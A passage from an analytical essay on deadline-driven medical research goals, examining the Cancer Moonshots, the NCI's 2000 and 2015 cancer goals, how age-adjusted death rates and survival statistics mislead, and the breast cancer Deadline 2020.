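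Carpenter and colleagues, who criticize rushed approvals, accept that deadlines could be worthwhile overall if they speed up decisions enough to outweigh the harm. Cohen and colleagues estimate that December approvals cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they had no data on how many patients the same drugs helped. If regulators are usually too cautious, some haste may do good, but there is no obvious reason for them to be less cautious at the end of the year in particular.

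Scientists can also polish a result for too long, because without a rival or a deadline they can always justify one more experiment. A rough structure of a viral protein may be more useful in the first month of a pandemic than a precise one a year later, and other teams can improve it in the meantime. Hill and Stein acknowledge that competition can both speed up discovery and encourage scientists to share what they find.

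Some arrangements keep the benefit of a deadline while limiting the damage. Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators take a second look in January at drugs they approved in the December rush, or cap the number they approve in any month. A research sponsor could have outside scientists check a result before announcing it, even if that means missing the deadline. Sponsors can also promise a report instead of a discovery. Kennedy could have promised to publish, by September, a review of what existing studies showed about the causes of autism and how strong the evidence was for each. Scientists could have met that deadline without finding a new cause.

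## Setting a measurable goal: the 2016 and 2022 Cancer Moonshots

A sponsor can also avoid promising a discovery by setting a measurable goal. When Joe Biden launched the Cancer Moonshot as vice president in 2016, it aimed to make a decade's worth of progress in five years, a goal nobody could check. He relaunched it as president in 2022 with the goal of cutting the age-adjusted cancer death rate by at least half in 25 years, which anyone can track in government statistics.

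### A decade's worth of progress

Judging the 2016 promise would require choosing a unit of progress and working out how much of it a normal decade produces, and the program's leaders did neither. *The Cancer Moonshot*, the National Cancer Institute's page about the program, gives the goal as a decade of progress in "prevention, diagnosis, and treatment," which could all advance at different speeds.

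One way to measure progress is the cancer death rate. According to NCI, it fell by 1.4% a year from 2000 to 2015, which amounts to about 13% over a decade. Achieving the same reduction in five years would require a fall of 2.8% a year. The rate actually fell by 2.3% a year from 2016 to 2019. Five years at that pace would produce about eight years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. That would come close to the goal, but little of it could be due to the Moonshot, because Congress did not fund the program until December 2016 and research that began in 2017 would have saved few lives by 2019.

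The 21st Century Cures Act authorized $1.8 billion for the Moonshot over seven fiscal years, from 2017 to 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cancer Moonshot* (2023) notes that Congress later provided the full amount, which did not count against the usual limits on annual spending. The funding therefore continued for about two years after the five-year deadline.

The institute used it to support 250 research projects and more than 70 programs and consortia. These included a public atlas of how tumors develop, a shared database for cancer researchers, and networks for developing immunotherapies for adults and children. Soon after leaving office in 2017, Biden said the effort had got "a running start" but was "nowhere near finishing the race" (Healio, 2017). In February 2022, after the five years were up, the institute's director, Ned Sharpless, still called the first Moonshot "very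 much a work in progress."

The Congressional Research Service published its assessment the day before the funding expired. In its first four years, the program had produced thousands of scientific papers, 49 clinical trials and more than 30 patent filings, but its full effect on patients' health was unknown. New treatments can take decades to emerge from research, as some did after the National Cancer Act of 1971. The institute's own list of accomplishments mostly describes networks it built and studies it started. These may prove very useful, but the list does not show what a normal five years would have produced, so nobody can tell from it whether the institute achieved ten years' worth of progress or five.

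### Halving the death rate

Biden announced the second goal on February 2, 2022. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Sets Goal of Reducing Cancer Death Rate* promised to cut "today's age-adjusted death rate" by at least 50% over 25 years. It also promised to improve the experience of people living with and surviving cancer, but gave no way to measure that.

The announcement did not give the current cancer death rate. Sharpless gave it eight days later, in remarks that appear in The Cancer Letter's *NCI starts to unpack Biden's Moonshot 2.0 goal* (2022). The most recent rate was 146 deaths per 100,000 people, so the target was 73. Sharpless called this "very achievable" because the rate had already fallen substantially since the 1990s.

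The clearer goal did not bring in more money. Biden's announcement did not specify any funding. The administration later asked Congress to renew the Cures Act program through 2026 and provide $2.9 billion for 2025 and 2026, but by September 2023 nobody had introduced a bill to do so. ARPA-H, a new federal agency for ambitious health research, committed $240 million to cancer. The Congressional Research Service could not tell how many of the administration's other Moonshot programs were new rather than work agencies were already doing.

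Congress gave $1.8 billion to the 2016 Moonshot, whose goal could not be checked, but, at least at first, no dedicated funding to the 2022 Moonshot, whose goal was measurable. This suggests that legislators did not require a measurable goal before funding a program. It does not prove that vague goals attract more money, because political conditions changed between 2016 and 2023.

### What the death rate measures

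To calculate an age-adjusted death rate, statisticians find the death rate in each age group, then average these rates, weighting each by that group's share of a fixed "standard population."

Suppose cancer kills 50 of every 100,000 people under 65 each year and 1,000 of every 100,000 people over 65, and that 15% of the population is over 65. The overall rate is 192.5 per 100,000. Twenty years later, the rate in each age group has dropped by 10%, but 20% of people are now over 65, so the overall rate has risen to 216. If statisticians apply the original age mix to the new rates, they get about 173, which correctly shows the 10% fall in each group.

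Adjusting for age makes a big difference. Between 1962 and 1982, the number of cancer deaths in the United States rose by 56%, and deaths per 100,000 people rose by 25%, but the age-adjusted death rate rose by less than 9%, according to *Progress Against Cancer?* (Bailar and Smith, 1986). Bailar and Smith considered this rate the best single measure of progress because reported cases, like the survival figures that Otis Brawley criticized, can rise without any change in deaths. Reported cases of prostate cancer, for example, soared after companies began promoting a blood test for it. *Cancer Undefeated* (Bailar and Gornik, 1997) found that the rate of new cases doubled between 1974 and 1990 with no visible effect on deaths.

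The measure still depends on the choice of standard population. When death rates are falling among the young and rising among the old, as they were for much of the late 20th century, a younger standard population makes the trend look better. The choice also changes the rate itself. The National Cancer Institute once put the 1980 rate at 168, while Bailar and Smith, who used the 1980 population as their standard, calculated 185 for 1982. Whoever judges the Moonshot in 2047 must therefore use the same standard population for the first and last years.

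Politicians and officials also confused the death rate with the number of deaths. In September 2023 Biden described the goal as cutting American cancer deaths in half, according to Vote Smart's *Remarks by President Biden and First Lady Jill Biden* (2023). A White House web page restated the goal as preventing more than 4 million cancer deaths by 2047. Halving the death rate would not halve the number of deaths if the population kept growing and aging. A count of prevented deaths also depends on an estimate of how many people would otherwise have died.

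An earlier plan to halve the cancer death rate shows how much the change in the rate can differ from the change in the number of deaths. In June 1984, The Cancer Letter's *NCI Details How Year 2000 Goal Can Be Reached* reported the institute's estimate that annual deaths would rise from 414,000 in 1980 to 575,000 in 2000 if the rate stayed the same. Halving the rate would prevent 288,000 of those deaths, leaving 287,000, only 31% fewer than in 1980.

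### The projection to 2047

Fourteen months after Biden's announcement, *Opportunities for Achieving the Cancer Moonshot Goal of a 50% Reduction* (Shiels, Lipkowitz and colleagues, 2023) estimated where the death rate was heading. The researchers, led by the National Cancer Institute, used a federal cancer registry and national death records to examine new cases, survival and deaths from 2000 to 2019. They looked at all cancers together and at the six that cause the most deaths, which account for 57% of the total.

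| Cancer | Period | Average yearly change in death rate |
|---|---|---:|
| All cancers | 2000–2015 | −1.4% |
| All cancers | 2016–2019 | −2.3% |
| Lung | 2014–2019 | −4.7% |
| Colorectal | 2010–2019 | −2.0% |
| Breast | 2013–2019 | −1.2% |
| Prostate | 2000–2013 | −3.4% |
| Prostate | 2013–2019 | −0.6% |
| Liver | 2016–2019 | −0.5% |
| Pancreatic | 2006–2019 | +0.2% |
| All others | 2016–2019 | −1.7% |

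If the rate kept falling 2.3% a year, its latest overall trend, it would be 44% lower by 2047. To be 50% lower, it would have to fall by an average of 2.7% a year.

Anyone can reproduce these figures with the formula for compound decline. If *R* is the starting rate and *d* the yearly decline, the rate after *t* years is:

*R* × (1 − *d*)^*t*

If the rate fell by 2.3% a year for 25 years, it would end up 44% lower, going from 146 to about 82 (0.977^25 ≈ 0.559). The total fall is less than 57.5% (25 × 2.3%) because each year's percentage applies to a smaller rate than the year before.

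Halving the rate in 25 years requires an annual decline *d* that satisfies (1 − *d*)^25 = 0.5, so *d* = 1 − 0.5^(1/25), or about 2.73% a year.

The result is sensitive to small differences in pace. If the rate fell by 1.4% a year, as it did from 2000 to 2015, it would be only 30% lower after 25 years. If it fell by 2.3% a year for the first ten years, it would have to fall by 3.0% a year for the remaining fifteen to reach the target.

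The required pace also depends on the starting year. Sharpless's figure of 146 was the rate for 2019. Counting from then allows 28 years to halve it, which would require a decline of about 2.4% a year, barely faster than the trend Shiels and colleagues found. A president who says "today's" rate without naming a year leaves the required pace open to dispute.

Extending the overall trend is probably also a little optimistic, because much of the recent fall came from lung cancer. As lung cancer deaths become rarer, further drops do less to lower the total. Suppose lung cancer makes up a quarter of the death rate and falls by 4.7% a year, while everything else falls by 1.5%. The total falls by 2.3% in the first year but by only about 1.9% in the 25th. After 25 years it is down 41%, rather than the 44% that a steady 2.3% annual decline would give.

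### How much new research the goal needs

Most of the promised reduction would come from the trend continuing. Going from 146 to 73 means 73 fewer deaths per 100,000, and a continued decline of 2.3% a year would account for about 64 of those. Extra effort would have to prevent only about 9 more, or an eighth of the total. But the trend will continue only if people keep discouraging smoking and paying for screening and treatment, and new drugs may be needed as the gains from older ones run out.

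The opportunities that Shiels and colleagues identify consist largely of getting existing prevention, screening and treatment to more people. More people could quit smoking, have colonoscopies, take hormone therapy to prevent or treat breast cancer, or get tested and treated for the hepatitis viruses that can cause liver cancer. A separate modeling study, *Estimated US Cancer Deaths Prevented*, found that raising the use of recommended screening for lung, colorectal, breast and cervical cancer by 10 percentage points could prevent thousands of deaths. Monica Bertagnolli, then director of the National Cancer Institute, said that halving the cancer death rate would be "impossible" without addressing unequal access to care.

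The plan still relies on discoveries for the cancers that are improving least. Shiels and colleagues say doctors need new strategies for prostate, liver and pancreatic cancer. But new drugs don't necessarily save many lives. The Congressional Research Service cites an assessment that found substantial benefit in only 35% of 161 US approvals of treatments for solid cancers since 2017.

This mix makes the 2047 goal much more plausible than a cure by 1976, but it also makes it hard to tell what effect the goal had. If the rate falls 50%, a campaign that persuaded people to stop smoking in 2010 may deserve more credit than a laboratory that received Moonshot money in 2023.

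### Earlier promises to halve the rate

The National Cancer Institute had already tried in the 1980s to halve the cancer death rate. In 1984 its director, Vincent DeVita, presented a plan to reduce the rate from 168 deaths per 100,000 people in 1980 to 84 by 2000, an average decline of 3.4% a year.

DeVita's plan was unusually specific. Better treatment would supply 30 of the 50 percentage points, less smoking 15 and healthier diets 5. The plan relied on existing treatments, so the goal was mainly to deliver them. The institute wanted $1.445 billion for fiscal 1986, rising to more than $2 billion a year by 1990. The Cancer Letter argued that if Congress provided less and the goal was not met on time, people might be able to work out which strategies Congress had underfunded and how many people had died as a result.

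By July 1985 the institute had changed the baseline. Its new report, excerpted in The Cancer Letter's *NCAB Approves Year 2000 Report*, called for a rate 50% below the one projected for 2000, instead of 50% below the 1980 rate. Because the projection allowed for rising lung cancer, the new target was easier to meet. If the projected rate had been 180, for example, the target would have risen from 84 to 90. The date and the percentage stayed the same, so few people outside the institute were likely to notice the change.

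The report also set supporting targets for 2000. Adult smoking would fall from about 34% to 15% or less, and the share of women aged 40 to 70 having yearly mammograms would rise from 15% to 80%. The institute admitted that lung cancer deaths would keep rising for a while even if everyone stopped smoking immediately.

The death rate rose until 1991, then fell by 1.0% over the next three years, but in 1994 it was still 2.7% higher than in 1982. Bailar and Gornik wrote that hopes for a substantial reduction by 2000 had been "clearly misplaced." They attributed most changes in the rate to earlier detection or to changes in how many people got cancer. The plan had expected treatment to provide three-fifths of the reduction, but they found the effect of new treatments on deaths "largely disappointing."

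Bailar and Gornik correctly expected the death rate to keep falling because people had been smoking less. *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer* (Jemal, Ward and Thun, 2010) reports that by 2006 the rate was 21% below its 1990 level among men and 12% below its 1991 level among women. The institute had also expected a fall, but it came later than the institute predicted.

HHS, the US health department, chose a smaller target for the following decade. It aimed to reduce the rate by 21% from its 1999 level rather than halve it.

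The American Cancer Society, a charity, set a bolder goal in 1996, when its board challenged the country to halve the cancer death rate between 1990 and 2015. The board chose 1990 because the rate seemed to have peaked then, but six of the 25 years had already passed. The rate had changed by less than 1% between 1990 and 1994, so it would have had to fall by about 3.6% a year over the remaining 19 years to meet the goal.

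The rate actually fell by 26%, or about 1.2% a year, according to an evaluation that the American Cancer Society (2016) published. The evaluators estimated the 2015 rate by extending the trend from 2010 to 2014. They found much larger improvements for some cancers than for others:

| Cancer | Fall among men, 1990–2015 | Fall among women, 1990–2015 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lung | 45% | 8% |
| Colorectal | 47% | 44% |
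| Prostate | 53% | — |
| Breast | — | 39% |
| All others | 13% | 17% |
| Total | 32% | 22% |

The country came close to halving death rates for several cancers that doctors could prevent, catch early or treat, but made much less progress against the rest. The evaluators credited tobacco control, early detection and better treatment. They described the overall result as a glass half full. They recommended goals in a "sweet spot," more ambitious than what would happen anyway but not so unrealistic that the goal "tends to paralyze us."

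The evaluation could not show that the challenge saved any lives, because nobody knows how far the death rate would have fallen without it. The Society's figures still suggest that the second Moonshot's goal may be hard to reach, since it requires a decline more than twice as fast as the average from 1990 to 2015.

The Society used a better method to set its next target. It estimated how far death rates would fall if everyone's followed the trend among college graduates, and arrived at a 40% reduction between 2015 and 2035 (American Cancer Society, 2019), which requires a decline of about 2.5% a year. This is a form of reference-class forecasting, since a large group of Americans had already shown what was possible with existing medicine. Extending the same benefits to everyone else would still be difficult, because college graduates tend to have more money and smoke less.

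### After Biden left office

Six presidential elections fall between Biden's 2022 promise and its 2047 deadline, so others will have to explain any failure. Voters and legislators could partly make up for this by using yearly death rates to check, long before 2047, whether the country was falling behind. But the White House set no interim targets when it announced the goal. If the rate fell by the same percentage each year to reach 73 deaths per 100,000 people in 2047, it would be about 111 in 2032. If it fell by 2.3% a year, it would be about 116. That difference is easy to overlook unless somebody has promised to report it.

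The first of those elections returned Donald Trump to office. On January 15, 2025, five days before the change of president, the White House held a closing event for the Moonshot and released a report on its work. The *Fact sheet marking historic progress the Biden Cancer Moonshot convenes mission report* (2025) is now available only on an archived website. By then the administration had announced more than 120 programs, policies and resources, a count that again measured activity instead of deaths.

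The 2047 goal no longer appears to be working federal policy. In mid-2026 the National Cancer Institute's page on the Moonshot described the program in the past tense. It mentioned the 2022 relaunch but gave only the 2016 goal of a decade's progress in five years, leaving out the promise to halve the death rate. This is not a formal repeal, and the institute's staff may still pursue the same aims through the National Cancer Plan, a long-term framework from 2023. Bertagnolli said that year that there was "no dividing line" between the plan's priorities and the Moonshot's, according to the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2023).

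Funding began to shrink before Biden left office. Cures Act funding ended in September 2023, and federal funding for both the National Cancer Institute and NIH then fell for the first time since 2016, MDedge reported.

The newest death rates are not encouraging either. In September 2026, AACR reported that the U.S. cancer death rate had fallen 35% since 1991 (The Cancer Letter, *U.S. cancer death rate declined 35% since 1991*, 2026). AACR's *Cancer in 2021* (2021) had reported a 31% fall from 1991 to 2018. Going from 31% to 35% below the 1991 rate is a further drop of about 6%.

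The 2021 figure was three years old when AACR published it. If the 2026 figure is equally old, it runs to 2023, and the cancer death rate fell by about 1.2% a year after 2018. Because of rounding, the true pace could be from 0.9% to 1.5%, still well below the 2.7% the goal requires. The COVID-19 pandemic may explain part of the slowdown, since Americans missed more than 9.5 million cancer screenings. The pace could recover, but at 1.2% a year, the death rate would fall by about 26% in 25 years, the same reduction that left the American Cancer Society halfway to its goal in 2015.

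## Changing the goal as the date approaches: cancer by 2015 and breast cancer by 2020

A sponsor who realizes that it can't meet a deadline has five main options. Suppose a charity has promised that by 2030 it will have a vaccine that prevents a disease, and in 2028 its scientists say the vaccine won't be ready. The charity can admit that it will miss the date, or extend the date to 2035. It can reword the result and promise a vaccine in trials instead of one that works. It can change the measure and count how many volunteers produce antibodies instead of how many avoid the disease. Or it can take the promise off its website and hope that people forget.

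Rewording the result or changing the measure redefines the goal but keeps the date, so the charity can still announce a success in 2030. This isn't always dishonest. If scientists later learn that antibodies reliably predict protection, the charity has a good reason to count them. But it should announce the change, explain it, and still report how it did against the original promise. The American Cancer Society did this when it published an evaluation showing that the country had achieved only about half of the reduction the society had called for by 2015. The National Cancer Institute had been less open in 1985, when it made its target for 2000 easier by changing the baseline.

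### Why the institute chose 2015

Andrew von Eschenbach, a surgeon and cancer survivor, became director of the National Cancer Institute in 2002. In remarks to the institute's advisory board in February 2003, he announced the goal of eliminating "the suffering and death due to cancer" by 2015, and the board members responded with silence.

He gave his reasons in May, in an interview the institute published as *2015* (Miller, 2003). Cancer has to go through many steps before it kills, and he thought doctors could interrupt it at several of them by preventing it, finding it earlier or slowing its spread. They would eliminate some cancers and control the rest, so that patients lived with them as people live with diabetes. He wasn't promising a cure, and he did not expect to eliminate cancer itself in the foreseeable future.

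He justified the date by claiming that knowledge of cancer was growing exponentially, like a penny that doubles in value every day. The penny is worth 64 cents after a week and more than $5 million after 30 days. In June he told the board that cancer research was at about day 20. On day 20 the penny is worth about $5,200, roughly a thousandth of its value on day 30. This argument is hard to refute before the deadline because, with exponential growth, most of the progress would come at the very end.

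He cited the number of cancer research papers as a sign of exponential growth. It had risen from about 130,000 in 1971 to almost 1.5 million, doubling roughly every nine years. At that pace, there would be about two and a half times as many papers by 2015, and the ten doublings between day 20 and day 30 would take about 90 years. Useful knowledge might grow faster than the number of papers, but deaths would not necessarily fall at the same speed.

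The Cancer Letter's editors interviewed von Eschenbach for the trade newsletter in *Von Eschenbach Presents His "2015 Goal" As Logical Progression Of Cancer Program* (2003), and asked why he had named a year when his two predecessors had refused to make predictions. He said that he needed a timeline to get everyone in the field to commit to the work. When they contrasted cancer with the Moon landing, he replied, "We don't need to know everything about cancer. We need to just know enough." Doctors do often treat diseases they don't fully understand. But nobody could tell him how much knowledge would be enough or, therefore, how long it would take to get it.

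### What his advisers asked

By June the board had recovered from its surprise, and members questioned the NCI director at length. The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Defends Goal To Eliminate Suffering, Death From Cancer By 2015* (2003) reproduces much of the discussion. Ralph Freedman, a cancer specialist, warned that an unrealistic goal could cost the institute the confidence of patients and the people who care for them. Susan Love, a surgeon, liked the goal but asked, "how are you going to measure it?"

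Von Eschenbach replied that the institute still had to develop its measures. He expected that until about 2010 deaths would keep falling gradually and patients would live longer. Eventually, he said, the number of people dying of cancer would fall to zero. He also told the board that the institute would not write a strategic plan, because he didn't believe in plans that sit on a shelf, and that it would instead "get ready," "fire" and then "steer."

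Elmer Huerta, who ran a cancer screening center, worried that the public would misunderstand. A man whose wife had died of cancer had written to ask him whether the institute no longer wanted a cure. Huerta said the institute should explain itself if its definition of a cure was changing. Von Eschenbach agreed that this was a challenge.

Larry Norton, a breast cancer specialist, thought the 2015 goal was feasible. He pointed out that testicular cancer, childhood leukemia and Hodgkin's disease had each gone quickly from almost always fatal to usually curable, largely because of new drugs. These were good precedents for sudden progress against a particular cancer, but to meet the goal researchers would have needed similar success against every common cancer within 12 years.

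The American Association for Cancer Research endorsed the goal that July at a meeting where its officials also thanked von Eschenbach for a $2 million subsidy, according to The Cancer Letter's *AACR Thanks NCI For Funds, Provides Platform For Von Eschenbach's 2015 Goal* (2003). The association may have been sincere, but scientists who depend on a sponsor's money are poor judges of that sponsor's deadline.

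### The price of finishing by 2010

In April 2005, Senator Arlen Specter asked von Eschenbach whether more money could bring the date forward to 2010. Specter chaired the subcommittee that handled the institute's budget, and he had lost his hair to chemotherapy for Hodgkin's disease. He said many people would suffer in the five extra years. Von Eschenbach answered that he could speed up progress but could not predict by how much, and Specter told him to come back with a figure.

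*Money Would Speed Progress, NCI Says, But Backs Off Meeting 2015 Goal* (Goldberg, 2005) reprints an exchange between von Eschenbach and Specter at a hearing on May 11. Von Eschenbach said that by 2015 "no one who hears the words, 'You have cancer,' will suffer or die." He asked for $600 million a year, or $3 billion over five years, on top of a budget of $4.8 billion. Specter asked whether the money would move the date to 2010. Von Eschenbach said that in his opinion it would "close that gap."

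The institute's written answer in July, published as *A Message from NCI Director Dr. Andrew C. von Eschenbach*, was more cautious. The institute now wanted $4.2 billion over five years, but conceded that eliminating suffering and death "may not be fully achievable by 2010." The money would only narrow the gap between 2010 and 2015. Of this, $2.5 billion would go to an advanced technology program, and the rest to clinical trials and 15 more cancer centers.

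A senator who wanted faster progress proposed the 2010 date, and von Eschenbach accepted it before his institute had finished checking whether it was possible. The institute deserves some credit for correcting him publicly and in writing within about two months. But it still had no test for the elimination of suffering and death, so Congress could not have checked whether $4.2 billion had brought that goal any closer.

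The promise didn't bring in much money either. The House and Senate appropriations committees endorsed the 2015 goal that summer, but by November the institute's budget for the next fiscal year was in danger of shrinking. The country was at war and health costs were rising, so the budget might have been even worse without the goal. Still, von Eschenbach's deadline brought in far less money than the 1976 deadline had for Mary Lasker's campaign.

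### Survival and mortality

When von Eschenbach told Specter that two out of three patients survived cancer and that soon all three would, he was using the five-year survival rate, the share of patients still alive five years after diagnosis. The institute's written answer used the same measure and claimed that raising it from 65% to 90% by 2010 could save an additional 850,000 lives. In 2003, however, von Eschenbach had told Love that the final test would be the number of deaths.

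Even a five-year survival rate of 100% would not have met the goal, because a patient who dies of cancer six years after diagnosis counts as a survivor. The rate can also rise without anyone living longer, as Otis Brawley pointed out about the institute's claims from 1975. Steven Woloshin, Lisa Schwartz and Gilbert Welch, three physicians who study medical statistics, raised the same objection in a commentary that Goldberg published with the story. In their example, a test finds lung cancer in 1,000 men at 74 instead of 77, and five-year survival rises from 0% to 100%, although all the men still die at 80.

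The institute could have reached its 90% target in the same way. With a five-year survival rate of 65%, 350 of every 1,000 patients die within five years of diagnosis. If doctors diagnosed 250 of those patients early enough that they lived more than five years after diagnosis, the rate would rise to 90%, even if every patient died on the same day as they would have otherwise.

Screening also finds cancers that would never have harmed anyone. Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients with symptoms survive for five years, a rate of 40%. If doctors then diagnose another 1,000 people with harmless cancers, 1,400 of the 2,000 patients survive and the rate rises to 70%, even though the same 600 people die.

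The three physicians had compared the two measures for the most common American cancers since 1950 and found no relationship between them:

| Cancer | Five-year survival, start of period | Five-year survival, end of period | Change in death rate |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Stomach | 12% | 19% | Largest fall of any cancer studied |
| Prostate | 40% | 94% | Stable or rising |
| Melanoma | 49% | 88% | Stable or rising |

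Survival is a fair measure in a randomized trial, where doctors diagnose both groups of patients at the same point. It is a bad way to judge a national program that also promotes screening, because the program can raise survival figures just by finding more cancers sooner.

Von Eschenbach would have had much less progress to report if he had used the death rate. Fortune (2004) reported that, after adjusting for age, Americans were dying of cancer at about the same rate as in 1950 and 1970, while the rate for heart disease had fallen by 59% over roughly half a century. He may not have been trying to hide this. The National Cancer Institute had reported a 7% fall in cancer mortality over the previous decade in one of its budget plans, and survival was a common measure of progress at the time. But he had switched to a measure that made the goal look closer without telling Congress about the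 switch.

### The cancer center directors object

The directors of the country's main cancer centers met von Eschenbach in Dallas on November 6 and 7, 2005. The meeting was closed, but attendees described it as very blunt. Goldberg (2005), in *Scientists, Advocates Voice Objections To Von Eschenbach's Conflicts, 2015 Goal*, reports that the directors were frustrated with a goal many considered vague and unrealistic. They were also short of money. The institute expected to fund only the top 14% of standard grant applications, and one director complained that "all we get from NCI is a lot of platitudes."

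They asked John Mendelsohn, president of the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, to lead a group that would draw up something better. Von Eschenbach had spent most of his career at the same hospital, so the challenge came from an insider. Mendelsohn said the 2015 goal was fine as an aspiration, but the directors could not produce a plan for delivering it. He asked whether it wouldn't be great to reduce pain and death by 50%, 75% or 80%, instead of worrying whether they could do it all by 2015.

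Mendelsohn wanted a blueprint, "because blueprints don't have timelines." A builder can't predict from the blueprint alone when a building will be finished, since that also depends on materials and money. Mendelsohn pointed out that a new drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, so scientists would already have to be close to discovering any drug that would make a difference by 2015.

Von Eschenbach described the same meeting differently in his column in the National Cancer Institute's newsletter, headlined "Cancer Center Directors Helping to Chart Path to 2015." He acknowledged that many directors thought the timeline was too ambitious, but wrote that they would help set "intermediate milestones for reaching the 2015 goal." Mendelsohn, however, told Goldberg that the word "milestone" might not even appear in the group's work. Readers of the newsletter would have thought the directors were refining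 the deadline, when they were trying to get away from it.

Mendelsohn's approach was more honest, but his blueprint had no dates, so it gives the public little to check. He could have kept dates for the parts that doctors already understood. He said, for example, that if everyone stopped smoking, lung cancer would fall by 85% in about 15 to 20 years. A sponsor could set yearly targets for smoking and screening, and set no dates for treatments that nobody had discovered yet. An expert panel estimated in 2003 that better prevention, mainly changes in behavior such as quitting smoking, could lower cancer mortality by 29% by 2015. That would have been a bold goal, and far more realistic than von Eschenbach's.

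### How the goal disappeared

Von Eschenbach became acting head of the FDA in September 2005 while remaining director of the cancer institute, and he began to talk about the goal differently in each job. In December he still told the institute's readers that 2015 was "a bold and ambitious goal." The following February he said that the date might be 2014, 2015 or 2016, but that nobody questioned the goal itself.

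Goldberg and Goldberg (2006), in *As Von Eschenbach Prepares For New Assignment, 2015 Goal Faces Uncertainty*, report that von Eschenbach presented the goal differently to two audiences in March. Speaking to an industry group as head of the FDA, he said he "personally would like" a health system in 2015 in which nobody suffered or died from cancer, which made the goal a wish rather than a commitment. The next day he gave the cancer institute's staff what some of them called his usual sermon about the goal.

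The institute also released a strategic plan that day, three years after he had told his advisers that it would not write one. The plan ran to 81 pages and listed 50 steps. One was to gain "a full understanding of genetic susceptibility and cancer causation," a major scientific discovery that would be hard to schedule. The plan gave no details of programs or recommended funding.

By May, von Eschenbach had stopped mentioning the goal in his FDA speeches, and officials at the cancer institute were increasingly reluctant to bring it up (Goldberg, 2006, *Alliteration And Prayer Were His Tools For Making Progress Possible For People*). Neither he nor the institute had announced that they were abandoning it. This was the least honest of the changes, because people who had believed the promise never learned that von Eschenbach had given up on it.

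The goal did affect research while it lasted. For two years von Eschenbach cut funding for the institute's divisions by 5% and moved the money to areas he thought would help meet the deadline, such as nanotechnology, the study of proteins, and computing. Some of this work may have been worthwhile, but he took money from existing programs to meet a deadline that many leading scientists thought impossible.

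The Nobel laureate biologist Paul Nurse wrote in January 2006 that the 2015 goal could not be justified "even as a statement of aspiration," because politicians and the public would lose trust in scientists when they failed to deliver. There is much stronger evidence that scientists lost confidence in von Eschenbach than that the public lost confidence in science. According to Big Think, Harold Varmus, who later ran the National Cancer Institute, said the claim was not based on reality. At its average rate of decline in those years, the US cancer death rate would have fallen by only about 16% between von Eschenbach's announcement and the deadline.

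### Von Eschenbach's admission

In 2016, a year after the deadline, von Eschenbach told the medical news site MedPage Today that the announcement had been the biggest mistake of his life. In the interview, *Andrew von Eschenbach and the Cancer Cure* (2016), he compared the announcement to choosing the right operation but performing it badly. He still believed in the idea but said he had "screwed it up" by launching it in a way nobody understood. He had meant that doctors would control cancer, and he had never used the word "cure."

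He remembered correctly that he had distinguished between controlling and curing cancer from the start, so he wasn't changing the promise after it failed. But the distinction does not excuse the miss, because he had told Specter that nobody diagnosed with cancer would suffer or die from it, and that did not happen under any definition of control. He also said he had not realized people would misunderstand him, although Huerta had warned him in June 2003 that they would.

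He defended the idea itself with a story about meeting several Nobel laureates who had criticized the goal. He told them that basic scientists wanted to understand how an airliner could fly to Paris and land there, whereas he only wanted to stop it from landing, which he said his five-year-old grandson could do with a few tools and 48 hours. By his account, the biologist David Baltimore, one of his fiercest critics, then conceded that he might have a point.

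The analogy leaves out the hardest part of treating cancer. The grandson doesn't have to keep the plane working when he stops it, but a doctor has to stop the tumor without killing the patient. Von Eschenbach admitted that he had explained the goal badly, but not that 12 years had been far too short.

### Ending breast cancer by 2020

On September 20, 2010, the National Breast Cancer Coalition set its own deadline. Its *Breast Cancer Deadline 2020® 2nd Annual Progress Report* (2012) gives the promise as "the end of breast cancer by January 1, 2020." The Coalition committed to publishing a report every year so that people could hold it, and everyone else working on the disease, to account.

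In its 2012 report, the Coalition wrote that there had been no major advances in treatment over the past year. Breast cancer had killed 119 American women a day in 1991, and the Coalition expected it to kill 108 a day in 2012. At that rate of decline, it said, ending the disease could take "a few centuries." A straight line through the two figures reaches zero after about 200 years. The Coalition also refused to treat five-year survival as proof of progress, because an estimated 20% to 30% of women with invasive breast cancer have a recurrence, and many of them still count as survivors.

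The Coalition was less convincing about why a deadline would help. It argued that people in other fields often fail because they lack vision, willpower and leadership, rather than knowledge. Sidney Farber had said much the same about cancer in 1969. Yet the Coalition also wrote that researchers knew little about how to prevent breast cancer or deaths from it, and willpower could not make up for that lack of knowledge.

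The Coalition had a stronger case about how research money was spent. Of the $631 million that the National Cancer Institute spent on breast cancer research in 2010, only 9% went to prevention and 16% to finding causes. The Defense Department's breast cancer program spent 2% of its research grants on prevention. People who want to end a disease can reasonably object to such small shares, and a public deadline may have helped the Coalition get others to listen.

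### From ending the disease to knowing how

By 2020 the National Breast Cancer Coalition had changed the wording of its promise, at some point after the 2012 report. In its *Deadline 2020® White Paper*, it wrote that in 2010 it had set a deadline "to know how to end breast cancer," and that it was "remarkably close."

Adding the words "know how to" makes the promise much easier to keep. Edward Jenner tested a smallpox vaccine in 1796, but smallpox did not end until the late 1970s. The narrower goal was arguably more sensible for an advocacy group, which can encourage research but can't deliver a vaccine to every woman in the world. It would have been honest for the Coalition to tell its supporters that it had learned this and was changing the goal. Instead it wrote as though it had only ever promised the knowledge, which hid how far it had fallen short.

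The Coalition had not met the narrower goal either. Its main evidence was a preventive vaccine developed by a team it led. The team had designed a trial and begun the FDA's process for testing the vaccine in people, but did not expect to start the trial until late 2020, after the deadline. Many vaccines and drugs look promising in the laboratory and then fail in people, so nobody could know in January 2020 whether this one would prevent breast cancer.

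Even a successful first trial would not have shown that a vaccine prevents breast cancer, because early trials mostly test whether a vaccine is safe and whether the immune system responds to it. To show prevention, researchers would have to follow thousands of women for years. Suppose 3 in every 1,000 women in a trial would normally develop breast cancer each year. If 5,000 women received the vaccine and 5,000 a placebo, there would be about 15 cases a year in the placebo group. If the vaccine prevented half of all cases, there would be seven or eight in the vaccinated group, and after one year that difference could easily be due to chance. After five years the totals would be about 75 and 38, a difference much less likely to be due to chance.

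To its credit, the Coalition acknowledged that nobody could call the vaccine the beginning of the end of breast cancer until the research was complete. It also wrote that its progress would be inadequate until the disease was gone or no longer harmful. Readers could tell from this that breast cancer had not ended, but they could not tell that the Coalition had originally promised to end it.

### Whether the breast cancer deadline worked

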